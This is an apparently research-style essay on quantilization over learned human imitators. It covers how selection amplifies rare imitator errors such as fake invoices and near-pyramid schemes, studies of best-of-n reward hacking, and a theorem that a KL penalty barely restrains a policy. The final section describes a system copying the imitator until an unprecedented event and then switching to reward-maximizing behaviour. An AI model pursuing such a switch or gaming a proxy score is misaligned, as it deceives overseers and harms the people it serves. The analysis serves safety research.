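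Suppose the imitator solves the puzzle one time in 10,000. A 0.01-quantilizer then solves it one time in 100, and the designers would need $q = 0.0001$ to get a solution every time. At that $q$, the ratio bound allows any action to become up to 10,000 times as likely as it was under the imitator (own calculations). This is harmless for a Sudoku, because anyone can check a finished grid. For a business plan, a missing skill gives the designers a reason to lower $q$, and at a smaller $q$ very rare errors can fill the top slice.

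Taylor also considered gentler penalties that limit something closer to the average ratio of the system's probabilities to the imitator's than to the largest ratio. These penalties make it easier for the system to solve the puzzle but don't ensure that it does so in a human way, because it can still make some ways of filling in the grid far more likely than the imitator does.

### What the imitator's spread represents

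A Sudoku has a single solution, so a person who reliably solves it produces the same grid every time. If people are often this predictable, it is unclear what a quantilizer has to choose from. This question came up in March 2019, after AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarized Taylor's and Carey's work in issue 48 of his Alignment Newsletter, which was posted on LessWrong.

A reader asked Shah where the base distribution comes from, since a very accurate predictor of one person leaves almost nothing to select from, and a poor predictor's spread reflects the learning algorithm more than the person. The person could add variation by deliberately acting at random, but the reader didn't see how anyone would do that.

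The objection is stronger than it first looks. Suppose a manager would certainly run a weekend discount, but her imitator gives the discount a probability of 0.97 and spreads the other 0.03 over things she would never do. If actions with a third of that 0.03 score higher than the discount, a 0.01-quantilizer never runs the discount and does only things she would never do (own calculation). When a person is perfectly predictable, any improvement over imitating her has to come from the imitator's mistakes, and so does any harm she wouldn't have caused.

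But the objection treats two kinds of spread as one. An imitator may be uncertain because it lacks information, such as which manager it is imitating or what she read last week. If it gives bundling a 5% chance, and 5% of managers who fit the description do bundle, its spread matches real human variation and contains no error. Exploitable errors come from poor fit, as when the model gives 0.4% to something no manager would ever do. A quantilizer over a large pool of people can work with the first kind of spread, and only a quantilizer over one predictable person depends entirely on mistakes.

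Missing information can still cause harm that doesn't show up in the pooled figures. Suppose one manager in 200 sells off the entire stock at a steep discount because the lease is about to end, which brings in a lot of sales and does no damage. The imitator has no information about leases and correctly gives the sell-off a probability of 0.005. If the sell-off has a proxy utility of 80, a 0.01-quantilizer chooses it half the time, almost always in shops whose lease is not ending and which then have nothing left to sell (own calculation). The managers' own sell-offs had zero hidden cost. $M(a)$ and $H(a)$ therefore have to be compared in the situation the system actually faces. No manager with a secure lease would sell everything, so the sell-off is an exploitable error in those shops.

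The reply in the 2019 thread, whose writer admitted to having no great answer, proposed varying what occurs to the person. The designers could give a very accurate predictor a range of starting conditions and use the resulting range of actions. If the person is choosing from a list, the designers could shuffle it or present it differently. In a physical setting, they could predict what she would do if she felt slightly warmer or colder, or if some random words had just come to mind.

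This answers the part of the objection about spread. The variation now comes from the person, and the designers decide how much there is instead of accepting whatever spread training produces. They can also check some of it, for instance by showing shuffled lists to real people and comparing their choices with the predictions.

Varying the starting conditions is still not safe, however, as an example in the reply shows. If the decision is whether to wear a jacket, changing the temperature that the person feels makes the decision worse. As in the lease problem, the action suits the imagined conditions, but the system carries it out in the real ones. Stranger starting conditions also take the predictor further from its training data, where its fit is likely to be poorer. According to the reply, such problems would be rare, and designers could vary the conditions differently in each domain.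 That seems right for choosing among sales campaigns but is less reassuring where a bad choice can't be undone.

Someone else in the thread suggested replacing the model of humans with a measure of each action's impact, roughly how much it changes what the system could achieve afterwards. Drastic actions would then have a low base probability. This would remove the imitator's errors, but safety would depend on someone getting the impact formula right instead of on the observation that people seldom cause catastrophes.

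### Selecting before or after imitation

The errors in $E$ reach the quantilizer's output because the designers train the imitator first and rank its samples afterwards. The quantilizer ranks the imitator's errors together with human actions and selects whichever score well.

The designers can instead select before training. They rank the recorded human actions, keep the top fraction $q$, and train a model on those alone, as Carey did. Because they rank only actions that people took, the ranking cannot favor an invoice scheme that only a model would produce. The trained model still makes mistakes, but nobody selects among its outputs, so its mistakes keep whatever probability training gave them. In the shop, fake invoices at 0.4% would stay near 0.4%, whereas a 0.01-quantilizer drawing on the imitator sends them 40% of the time.

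Carey gives two reasons his trained quantilizers could still fall short of the theory. They learn from only a sample of the distribution of human play, and they only approximate the top slice they are meant to copy. His simulated hopping robot shows how the approximation can go wrong. Networks predicted whether the demonstrator would move each of three joints backward, forward or not at all, and the robot then moved each joint by the average of the predicted movements. If demonstrators pushed a joint forward half the time and backward half the time, the robot would hold it still, which none of them did. This non-human action comes from the averaging and has nothing to do with the score.

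Filtering 1,000 recordings at $q = 0.01$ leaves only ten to learn from, and a designer who wants 1,000 after filtering has to collect 100,000. Carey had 3,835 recorded runs of the hopping robot, 901 of a car climbing a hill and 380 of a pinball game, so the top 1% would be about 38, 9 and 4 runs. People produced all the hopping runs in around four hours, so the top 1% is equivalent to two or three minutes of play (own calculations). Each run contains many separate movements, so a network has more to learn from than these counts suggest, although the movements within a run are closely related.

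With a small sample, the amount of human misconduct in the training data also depends on chance. Among 1,000 recorded months in the shop, about one should involve charging stored cards, and any such month would rank in the top ten. There is a 37% chance that the record contains no such month, in which case the model isn't trained on any fraud. There is another 37% chance that it contains exactly one, which makes a tenth of the training data fraud, and a 26% chance that it contains two or more (own calculations). Averaged over possible records, fraud is as common as in an ideal 0.01-quantilizer. Selecting before training protects against the imitator's errors but not against the managers' crimes. However, with only ten months selected, the designers can review them all and remove any fraud.

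Developers would rarely train a model from scratch on ten examples. They would more likely fine-tune one that had already learned from all 1,000 records or from a large body of text. The ten examples would do little to remove that model's existing errors, because log-loss never does much to correct them. But those errors would stay at roughly their original rate, and with luck the shop's owner would notice and stop a fraud that occurs at a rate of 0.4%.

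A comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a way to train on all the data. If each recording comes with its reward, developers can train a model to produce actions for a given level of reward, then ask it for a reward in the top 5% of those already observed. But only one training example in twenty comes from that top band, so mistakes there get a twentieth of the weight in the average loss. If an overall shortfall of 0.01 nats came entirely from the top band, 18% of the model's output there could be non-human (own calculation). Again, nothing in this procedure selects for harmful mistakes. If the developers ask for a reward higher than any in the record, the model has no human examples to follow at that level.

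### Training on the model's own best samples

The protection disappears if the records come from the model. Best-of-$n$ takes $n$ samples to produce one output, and another comment on the forum post suggests that developers could avoid this extra sampling by training a student model on filtered data. If that data consists of the imitator's own top-ranked samples, the ranking has already favored the errors before the student is trained. At $q = 0.01$, the fake invoices make up 40% of the student's training data.

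Once errors such as fake invoices are in the training record, log-loss heavily penalizes the imitator for giving them too little probability, so it learns them as it would any human habit.

Developers can repeat the process, feeding a model's outputs back into its training data so that the typical reward rises, and the target with it. They would keep asking for the work of a pretty good biologist while the model's learned standard for such work rose. The commenter who describes this suggests it as another option, without claiming to know whether it would be safer. The post's author replied that this gradual increase might avoid a sudden switch to imitating a deceptive AI, and at least seemed better than asking directly for a superhuman model. But the author wasn't much comforted, and thought it quite plausible that a continuous path runs from an average human to a very dangerous model.

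Repeated selection also makes rare errors more common. Suppose selection ranks a one-in-a-million error above everything else, each round keeps the top tenth of the model's samples, and each new model copies its training data exactly. The error becomes ten times as common each round, and after six rounds the model does nothing else. If half of each round's training data is original human records, the error becomes five times as common each round instead, and after nine rounds it levels off at half of the model's samples (own calculations).

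## How far the quantile limits the damage from imitator error

Keeping the best tenth of a model's samples six times in a row is equivalent to keeping the best millionth once, so a one-in-a-million error can become the model's only output. A designer who selects once, and mildly, amplifies errors much less, because a quantilizer can make a rare output at most $1/q$ times as common. Since errors in a good imitator are rare, this is a serious objection to equating selection over an imitator with ordinary optimization. Its strength depends on how common the errors are compared with $q$.

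### The error share

The top slice contains $q$ of the imitator's probability. The exploitable errors have a total probability of $\varepsilon$, so they can take up at most $\varepsilon$ of the slice, and they can't take up more than all of it. Dividing by $q$ converts probability inside the slice into the quantilizer's own probabilities, which gives

$$\text{error share} \;\le\; \min\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{q}\right).$$

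The quantilizer reaches this limit if the errors outrank every other action, or if some other actions rank higher but all the errors still fit into the slice. The second case happened in the shop, where fake invoices with a probability of 0.004 made up 40% of the choices at $q = 0.01$.

I calculated all the figures in the table, assuming that the error mass $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and that errors outrank everything else. The last column gives the same probability for best-of-$n$ sampling with $n = 1/q$, which is $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$.

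| Selection | Error share, quantilizer | Error share, best-of-$n$ |
|---|---|---|
| None (the imitator alone) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $q = 0.1$ | 1% | 1.0% |
| $q = 0.01$ | 10% | 9.5% |
| $q = 0.001$ | 100% | 63% |
| Maximizer that ranks an error first | 100% | – |

If the imitator produces an error once in a thousand draws and the score ranks that error highest, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ errs in one decision out of a hundred, while a maximizer using the same score errs every time. With the same imitator and score, a quantilizer with $q = 0.001$ also errs every time. Best-of-1,000 does somewhat better, but only because there is a 37% chance that none of its thousand draws contains the error.

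To keep the error share at or below $s$, designers need an imitator with error mass $\varepsilon \le s \cdot q$. At $q = 0.01$, a 1% share requires an error mass of at most 0.0001. For the same share, each tenfold cut in $q$ requires a tenfold cut in error mass.

The benefits of selection grow much more slowly than that. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average score is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean for the top 10% of actions, 2.67 for the top 1% and 3.37 for the top 0.1%. Going from $q = 0.1$ to $q = 0.001$ doesn't quite double the gain, but it can make errors a hundred times as common (own calculations). Strong selection gains more if the scores have a longer upper tail, but that tail may itself be a sign of errors in the score.

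### What the errors can cost

A limit on how often the quantilizer errs leads to a limit on harm. Let $h$ be the average hidden cost of human behavior and $c_{\max}$ the largest hidden cost that any action can have. Take any action in the top slice that isn't an exploitable error. Either it does no harm or the imitator makes it no likelier than humans do, since otherwise it would be an exploitable error. All such actions together contribute at most $h$ to the cost inside the slice, and the exploitable errors contribute at most $\varepsilon \cdot c_{\max}$. Dividing by $q$ gives

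$$\text{expected hidden cost} \;\le\; \frac{h + \varepsilon \cdot c_{\max}}{q}.$$

Suppose human behavior has an average hidden cost of 0.000001, the worst possible action has a hidden cost of 1, and $q = 0.01$. A quantilizer over the true human distribution then has an expected cost of at most 0.0001. If the imitator has an error mass of 0.001, the limit rises to about 0.1, a thousand times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the imitator's error (own calculations). The actual cost can equal the limit. In the shop example, the limit is $(1 + 0.004 \times 1{,}000)/0.01 = 500$, which equals the average hidden cost of the quantilizer that sends fake invoices.

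The gap is a thousandfold because the humans are so safe. The imitator's errors add more to the limit than the humans' own behavior does once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $h/c_{\max}$, which is one in a million here. So the safer the humans, the more accurate their imitator has to be before a designer can use the human safety record to predict the quantilizer's behavior. A limit of 0.1 is still a tenth of the damage a maximizer would do if it chose the worst action every time, so mild selection does help, but it protects less than Taylor's argument led the designer to expect.

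The formula is pessimistic because it treats every error as the worst possible one. If 99 in 100 of the shop's invoice errors were small overcharges with a hidden cost of 10, the average hidden cost per error would be 19.9 instead of 1,000, and the limit would fall from 500 to 108 (own calculation). But using the average requires knowing how bad the errors are, and Taylor's bound doesn't require that.

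### An imitator that stays within a fixed factor of humans

Designers can recover a guarantee of Taylor's kind if the imitator never makes any action more than $k$ times as likely as humans do. The quantilizer's probability for each action then satisfies

$$Q(a) \;\le\; \frac{M(a)}{q} \;\le\; \frac{k\,H(a)}{q} \;=\; \frac{H(a)}{q/k}.$$

This is the ratio bound for a quantilizer over the true human distribution, with $q/k$ in place of $q$. If the imitator at most doubles the probability of anything humans do, a 0.01-quantilizer over it is as safe, in the worst case, as a 0.005-quantilizer over the true human distribution. Its expected hidden cost is at most 200 times the human average. Designers could accept that bound or compensate by raising $q$ to 0.02.

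No finite $k$ exists, however, if the imitator gives any probability to something humans never do. Even a finite $k$ can be very large for long outputs. If a language model gives each token at most 1.01 times its human probability, a 1,000-token plan can still be $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, times as likely under the model as among humans (own calculation).

One way to enforce a factor $k$ is to use the classifier that separates human records from model samples. Its ideal output is $k/(1+k)$ when the imitator makes an action $k$ times as likely as humans do, so throwing out every sample that scores above 0.75 would enforce $k = 3$. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 would then raise $k$ slightly. The cutoff would remove the sound delivery schedule along with the invoice scheme. A real classifier only approximates the ideal one, so it would let some of the imitator's errors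 through.

### Why ratios chain and KL divergence does not

The argument for $k$ works because ratios multiply. If the quantilizer is within a factor of 100 of the imitator and the imitator is within a factor of 2 of humans, the quantilizer is within a factor of 200 of humans. Researchers more often use KL divergence, under which a system can be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to humans, while the system is far from humans.

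Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, use a small example to prove that a system can stay close to an imitator, and the imitator close to a trusted person, while the system's divergence from the person is infinite. For any limit $\delta$ between 0 and 1, suppose the person never takes a certain action, but the imitator and the system built on it both take it with probability $\delta/2$. The system's divergence from the imitator is zero, because they are identical. The person's divergence from the imitator, $\mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,M)$, is $-\ln(1-\delta/2)$, which is below $\delta$. Yet the system's divergence from the person is infinite, because the system sometimes does what the person never would. Cohen and colleagues add that training can typically achieve only a small $\mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,M)$.

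The infinite divergence exaggerates the problem here, since the system misbehaves only with probability $\delta/2$. But the failure also occurs with finite divergences. Suppose one manager in a million sends fake invoices, while the imitator gives them a probability of 0.004. At $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer's divergence from the imitator is 3.94 nats, and the imitator's divergence from the managers is only 0.03. Adding the two would suggest that the quantilizer is at most 3.97 nats from the managers, but the true figure is 7.26. The largest probability ratios do multiply correctly, with 100 from quantilizer to imitator, 4,000 from imitator to managers, and 400,000 from quantilizer to managers (own calculations).

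The imitator's 4,000-fold excess affects 40% of the quantilizer's output. It affects only 0.4% of the imitator's own output, so it barely changes the average that KL divergence measures.

Both measures are Rényi divergences, a family indexed by a number called the order. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) assigns order 1 to KL divergence and infinite order to the logarithm of the largest ratio, and shows that the divergence never falls as the order rises. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) states that these divergences don't obey the triangle inequality in general, and proves a weaker version that mixes different orders. The triangle inequality does hold at infinite order, and *Simulation of Random Variables under Rényi Divergence Measures of All Orders* (2018) shows that the largest gap in log-probability, taken in either direction, is a true distance.

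KL divergence can still be chained if the second link meets a stricter standard. *Shifted Composition III* (2024) gives the inequality, which for a system $S$, an imitator $M$ and humans $H$ reads

$$\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,H) \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,M) + \ln\!\left(1 + \chi^2(M\,\|\,H)\right).$$

The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2(M\,\|\,H)$, sums $(M(a)-H(a))^2/H(a)$ over all actions, so it grows large when the imitator makes rare human actions common. In the variant shop it is about 16, and the inequality puts the quantilizer at most 10.7 nats from the managers, compared with a true value of 7.26 (own calculation). The divergence is infinite if the imitator does anything humans never do, so it gives no limit in the original shop.

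The choice of measure also affects how often a system can make a single rare error. If the imitator makes an error with probability one in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer makes it at most once in 10,000 decisions. The quantilizer can multiply the imitator's probability of any action by at most 100, which is a log ratio of $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. A system that only has to keep its *average* log ratio within 4.6 nats can make the same error 38% of the time, if it behaves exactly like the imitator the rest of the time (own calculation).

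### What the training loss can guarantee

None of this makes log-loss worthless to a designer who quantilizes. If the imitator gives a total probability of $\varepsilon$ to things humans never do, it has only $1 - \varepsilon$ left for everything they do, and its predictions of human actions must suffer accordingly. The result is

$$\varepsilon \;\le\; 1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,M)} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,M),$$

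and the mixture that sends fake invoices reaches the first of these limits exactly. The limit is hardly looser for things that humans do very rarely. If they do something once in a million times and the divergence is 0.0001 nats, the imitator can do it at most about 1.06 times in 10,000 (own calculations).

Combined with the ratio bound, this means that the share of non-human actions in a quantilizer's output is at most $\mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,M)/q$. Training reduces the divergence in this direction, and the bound holds without anyone knowing which actions are harmful. But the divergence must be very small for the bound to be useful. At $q = 0.01$, guaranteeing a share of at most 1% requires a divergence of at most 0.0001 nats for the whole action, or an average of a ten-millionth of a nat per token for a plan of 1,000 tokens (own calculation). A developer could hardly detect so small an error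 amid the natural unpredictability of people.

### A pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues describe an imitator for which $k$ is 1. It keeps every model of the human that is reasonably plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. If a correct model of the human is among them, the imitator is never more likely than the human to take any given action. They show that designers can make the probability of always keeping the correct model as high as they like by setting the plausibility threshold low enough.

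The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, because the models disagree. The imitator uses the remaining probability to ask a human for help. It asks less often over time, since the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum even over unlimited steps.

Cohen and colleagues prove their safety result for a system whose KL divergence from this imitator is kept small, but the same property protects a quantilizer. Suppose two models of the shop's managers remain plausible, and one gives fake invoices a probability of 0.004 while the other gives them zero. The pessimistic imitator gives them zero and asks for help with a probability of 0.004. If asking for help ranks last, a 0.01-quantilizer never sends the invoices. It still charges stored cards one time in ten, as a quantilizer over real managers would, and its average hidden cost falls from 500 to 100 (own calculation).

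Building one is difficult because, according to Cohen and colleagues, nobody knows how to compute even an approximation efficiently. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might be progress, but they are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. If all the models shared a mistake, the lowest of their probabilities would contain it too.

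### Repeated choices

So far the quantilizer has made one choice. If it selects separately at each of $T$ steps, the ratio bound loosens to $(1/q)^T$, but how much this matters depends on the kind of harm.

For errors that do harm on their own, selecting at every step is no worse than selecting once among whole plans. Suppose the imitator errs with probability 0.00001 at each of 100 steps. Selecting at $q = 0.01$ at each step raises this to at most 0.001 per step, so the chance of at least one error is at most about 9.5%. If the system instead ranks whole 100-step plans and selects once at $q = 0.01$, it can raise the chance of an error from about 0.1% to 10% (own calculations).

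Even with a flawless imitator, quantilizing each step separately gives much weaker protection against harmful combinations of steps. Suppose the shop's system makes one choice a week for ten weeks, and the score is the cash taken that week. It offers advance orders, postpones a delivery, fills the oldest orders with money from the newest customers, and offers more advance orders. Each week, one manager in ten would do the same in that situation, but only one in ten billion would do it for ten weeks running, which would amount to something close to a pyramid scheme. If these steps bring in the most cash, a 0.1-quantilizer applied each week is certain to run the scheme. Quantilizing once over ten-week plans keeps the chance to at most one in a billion (own calculations).

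Selecting among whole plans is safer than selecting every week with the same $q$, but it achieves less. If weekly scores follow a bell curve and vary independently, choosing from the top 10% every week gains 17.5 weekly standard deviations over ten weeks, while choosing once from the top 10% of ten-week plans gains 5.5. The designer could also select every week but more gently. Keeping the total ratio at 100 over ten weeks requires a weekly $q$ of 0.63, which gains 6.0 in total. Selecting once from the top 1% of whole plans has the same total ratio and gains 8.4 (own calculations). So a designer who accepts a fixed total ratio should select among whole plans, if the system can rank them.

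*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The unknown cost becomes an unknown penalty in the reward for each step. This generalizes repeated quantilization under the assumption that costs at different steps are independent. The resulting policy needs no memory of earlier steps, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time, so it is not fundamentally harder to compute than an ordinary optimal policy. But the pyramid scheme violates the independence assumption unless the state keeps track of unfilled orders, because the harm comes from the combined actions of many weeks.

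Some robotics systems already select repeatedly. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated robot arm. A learned model proposes up to 75 short movements, a second program scores them, and the robot carries out the best one for five control steps before choosing again. An attempt lasts up to 200 control steps, so the robot makes up to 40 selections. The ratio bound for a whole attempt is then $75^{40}$, or about $10^{75}$ (own calculation), which is too large to rule anything out.

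### Estimating the error mass

Any limit on the error share depends on the error mass $\varepsilon$, which designers can estimate only by examining the imitator's outputs. The chance that $n$ independent samples contain no error is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/\varepsilon$. After 30,000 samples without an error, designers can therefore be 95% confident that $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0001, the level required for a 1% share at $q = 0.01$. If they find one error, they need about 47,000 samples in total to support the same claim (own calculation). If they retrain the imitator to remove that error, they must start sampling again, because the earlier samples came from a different imitator.

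Reviewers need to read only the top 1% of samples, and reading those 300 is equivalent to testing the quantilizer 300 times. In general, they need to read $3/s$ samples, where $s$ is the acceptable share of errors, whatever the value of $q$. A smaller $q$ only increases the number of samples the imitator has to generate (own calculation).

This assumes that reviewers recognize errors. If they catch only half, they need 60,000 samples. Errors they can't recognize are the most likely to remain after testing, since developers will have removed the ones reviewers could see. The estimate also holds only for situations like those in the test, so an imitator that passes in shops with secure leases might fail in shops that are about to close.

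### Discarding the top of the ranking

Exploitable errors do the most damage when they rank at the very top, so a designer might exclude the top of the ranking. The forum question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end* proposes sampling from between the 90th and 99th percentiles instead of the whole top tenth.

In the shop example, the two frauds are the highest-scoring actions and have a combined probability of 0.005 under the flawed imitator, so a system that discards the top 0.5% and draws from the next 1% always launches the product line. The average proxy utility falls from 76 to 60, and the average hidden cost falls from 500 to zero (own calculations).

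Discarding the top works because the frauds outrank everything else. Suppose the fake invoices scored 55 instead of 90, just below the product line. An ordinary 0.01-quantilizer would then never choose them, because the top 1% would end inside the product line. A system that discarded the top 2% and drew from the next 1% would send fake invoices 40% of the time (own calculation). Discarding the top doesn't change the ratio bound, since each action in the remaining band still becomes at most $1/q$ times as likely. It therefore gives no better worst-case guarantee than ordinary quantilization, and a lower score.

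The designer also has to locate the top of the distribution from samples. With 200 samples, a natural version of the cut discards the best one and picks at random between the next two. The number of frauds among the 200 varies, and when there are two or more, discarding one sample leaves at least one fraud. This system commits a fraud about 17% of the time, compared with 50% for the ordinary 0.01-quantilizer and none for the ideal version of the cut (own calculation).

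One respondent to the forum question considers cutting the top fine when most of the risk comes from edge cases that score at the 99.99th percentile but are actually bad, and when a 99th-percentile action is good enough, as in stacking blocks. The respondent argues that it fails for goals like curing cancer, because the designer wants the system to do something unlikely and can't also restrict it to likely things. A designer could chain many 99th-percentile actions together, but would lose the guarantee for the whole sequence.

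Another respondent explains that quantilizers are optimal under a particular assumption about how the proxy can go wrong. If the proxy gets worse faster toward the top, cutting off the top can be optimal. If the score is the true value plus random noise with a long tail, and the designer knows both distributions, the designer can calculate the best percentile and always take the action there. But the respondent warns that small mistakes about the distributions can change the answer considerably. An imitator's errors make such mistakes likely, because those errors put actions in the tail that the designer had no reason to expect there.

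### How suddenly the damage grows

Halving $q$ can at most double the error share, because the top slice at $q/2$ lies inside the top slice at $q$ and so can't contain more total error. The same limit applies to the expected hidden cost, and to doubling $n$ in best-of-$n$ (own derivations). A common criticism of quantilization is that each reduction in $q$ seems to improve performance while adding risk, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. These bounds limit how sudden that failure can be.

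Lowering $q$ increases the share of errors in the slice only when errors are rarer at the bottom edge than in the slice as a whole. If they cluster near the edge, a smaller $q$ removes them, as it removed the fake customer reviews.

A designer who tightens gradually should thus get some warning. If an error mass of 0.00001 sits at the top of the ranking, the error share is 0.01% at $q = 0.1$ and rises to 0.1%, 1% and 10% with each tenfold cut in $q$. If the designer tests 1,000 decisions at each setting, about ten errors should turn up at $q = 0.001$, before the share reaches 10%. A designer who jumps from $q = 0.1$ to $q = 0.0001$ will probably see no errors before the jump, and then one decision in ten will be an error (own calculations). Gradual tightening gives no protection if a single error is catastrophic or if nobody can recognize the errors.

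Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied how true quality changes as selection gets stronger in best-of-$n$ and related methods. With more samples, the winning output is more likely to be one that the proxy overrates. They compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item most. Earlier experiments, reviewed in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), had found that performance first rises and then falls as $n$ grows. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that true quality either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once.

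The theorem as printed requires only that true quality be bounded and never negative, which seems too weak to guarantee that more selection past the peak can only make things worse. Let $x$ be an output's rank on the proxy, from 0 to 1, and let its true quality be $x - x^{10} + x^{100}/2$. Most outputs near the top are then poor, but the very highest-scoring ones are good again. The average quality of best-of-$n$ is 0.41 at $n = 1$, 0.53 at $n = 3$, 0.31 at $n = 50$ and 0.46 at $n = 1{,}000$, so it rises, falls and rises again (own calculation). The theorem does hold for best-of-$n$ if true quality has a single peak as the proxy score rises. Even then, it doesn't tell the designer where the peak is, and quality that is still improving may be about to fall. It also doesn't cover quantilizers, which give no probability to actions below the slice.

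Khattar and colleagues measured how their robot's unsafe choices increase with the number of candidate movements. To imitate a flawed score, they added errors to the scoring program, such as random shifts with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters in the predicted positions of objects. They counted decisions in which the best-scoring movement that looked safe in fact broke a safety rule. The count rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75, so 15 times as many candidates produced 1.7 times as many unsafe choices. Part of the increase may come from the counting, since they left out decisions in which no candidate looked safe, and those become rarer with more candidates. When they instead added errors to the simulated motion of the arm, the counts roughly tripled, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42.

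This growth is far below the worst case. Over all 60 tasks, going from one candidate to 75 with a flawed score lowered the share of attempts that broke a safety rule from 10.3% to 9.1%, although a perfect score would have lowered it to 4.5%. But selection increased violations on some tasks. When the robot had to place a banana and the scoring program underestimated how strongly the arm would respond, violations rose from 40% of attempts with five candidates to 80% with 50. Khattar and colleagues picked out such tasks because they showed the effect, and each had only ten attempts per setting. They also didn't compare the robot's movements with what a person would do, so the results show how selection exploits a bad score but don't measure how far an imitator departs from human behavior.

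Milder selection helped somewhat. The robot drew one of the 75 candidates at random, with higher scores more likely, instead of always taking the best-scoring one. When the arm was underestimated, the best setting raised safe completions from 48.7% to 53.0% of attempts and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. When object positions were shifted, the improvement was smaller, with violations falling from 9.8% to 8.2%, and very mild selection lost most of the benefit of having a score. The best setting depended on the kind of error, which a designer would not normally know in advance.

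## How cheaply an optimizer can leave human behaviour: a theorem and an experiment

The robot experiments leave open how far a system can depart from human behavior while it stays close to an imitator, and Cohen and colleagues address that question. They study reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a system to earn more reward. Developers often keep such a system near an imitator by subtracting a penalty from its reward,

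$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,M),$$

where $S$ is the system, $M$ is the imitator and $\beta$ is the price of each nat of divergence. Alternatively, they can set a budget, which is a fixed number of nats the system may use.

Cohen and colleagues prove that a budget on divergence from the imitator does little to restrain a system when the imitator is an ideal Bayesian learner and something happens that it has never seen before. Some policy (a rule for choosing actions after any history) then earns nearly the highest possible score with only a small total divergence, whose size doesn't depend on how safe the humans were. They published a later version with the same abstract at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025.

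### An imitator that rules almost nothing out

The ideal learner in the theorem is Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It considers every computer program that could be generating the humans' actions and gives each one a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. After each human action, the learner raises the weight of the programs that made the action likely and lowers the rest. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. No computer can carry this out exactly, but Cohen and colleagues treat it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning.

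The learner's open-mindedness causes the trouble. Suppose it has watched the shop's managers for years, and every order has come from inside the country. One program that fits the record is "act like an honest manager". A slightly longer program also fits it: "act like an honest manager until the first order from overseas, and after that do whatever brings in the most sales". The two programs make identical predictions about every month on record, so the longer one keeps its initial weight relative to the shorter one, however many such months the learner sees. When the first overseas order arrives, the learner therefore gives some probability to the managers starting to maximize sales, although none of them would.

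People know that a manager's honesty doesn't depend on where an order comes from, but the learner starts without this knowledge and discounts the longer program only for its extra length.

### Theorem 1

The theorem measures length with Kolmogorov complexity, written $K(x)$, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes $x$. Let $U$ be the proxy utility and let $E$ be an event that has just happened for the first time, such as the first overseas order. Let $x$ be the history so far, and $M(x)$ the probability that the imitator gave to it. Pick any target $v$ below the best average score that is achievable from here, judged by the learner's own model of the world. Then some policy $S$ has an average score above $v$ and satisfies

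$$\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,M) \le \Delta \ln 2, \qquad \Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,M(x)\big) + d.$$

The constant $d$ covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. The divergence covers every action from now to the end of the system's life, under whichever observations make it largest. (The theorem as printed divides by $\ln 2$ instead of multiplying. That bound is about twice as large, so it is still true, but the last step of the proof supports the tighter one.)

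The bound depends on how briefly someone could describe the goal and the triggering event, not on the humans' conduct or how long the system has left to run. A score that just adds up rewards has a very short description, and so do many events.

The proof generalizes the example of the two programs in the shop. It uses a policy that searches for a way to score above $v$ and then follows it. For each program the learner considers, there is a twin that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and afterwards predicts that policy's actions. The twin needs at most $\Delta$ extra bits, so its starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's. Since $E$ has never happened, the two have made the same predictions and the ratio of their weights hasn't changed. Summed over all programs, the twins have a total weight of at least $2^{-\Delta}$, so the learner gives any sequence of future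 actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it. The logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the learner's is therefore at most $\Delta \ln 2$. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm, so it is also at most $\Delta \ln 2$.

If $\Delta$ were 20 bits, the learner would assign the high-scoring policy a probability of at least about one in a million. A system could then follow that policy for the rest of its operation with a total KL divergence from the learner of at most 13.9 nats (own calculation).

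The formula includes the term $K(v\,M(x))$ because the search needs a stopping threshold, and the quantity it can compute is the average score multiplied by $M(x)$. That product is usually tiny, but it can still have a short description. If $M(x)$ is around $2^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, the exponent takes about 30 bits to write down. Ten more bits of precision bring $v$ to within 0.2% of the best achievable average, and marking where the numbers end takes a few more (own calculation).

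It is hard to say how large $\Delta$ would be in practice. Cohen and colleagues call $d$ small, and it is small for a computer program. A round figure of 1,000 bits equals 125 characters of code, which may well be too short for the search. The same 1,000 bits equal 693 nats, or an average of 0.0007 nats per token over a system's lifetime of a million tokens (own calculations).

A system can also save its budget by copying the imitator exactly until some unprecedented event occurs, then use the whole budget to switch to the high-scoring policy. It can do this in any task without a deadline.

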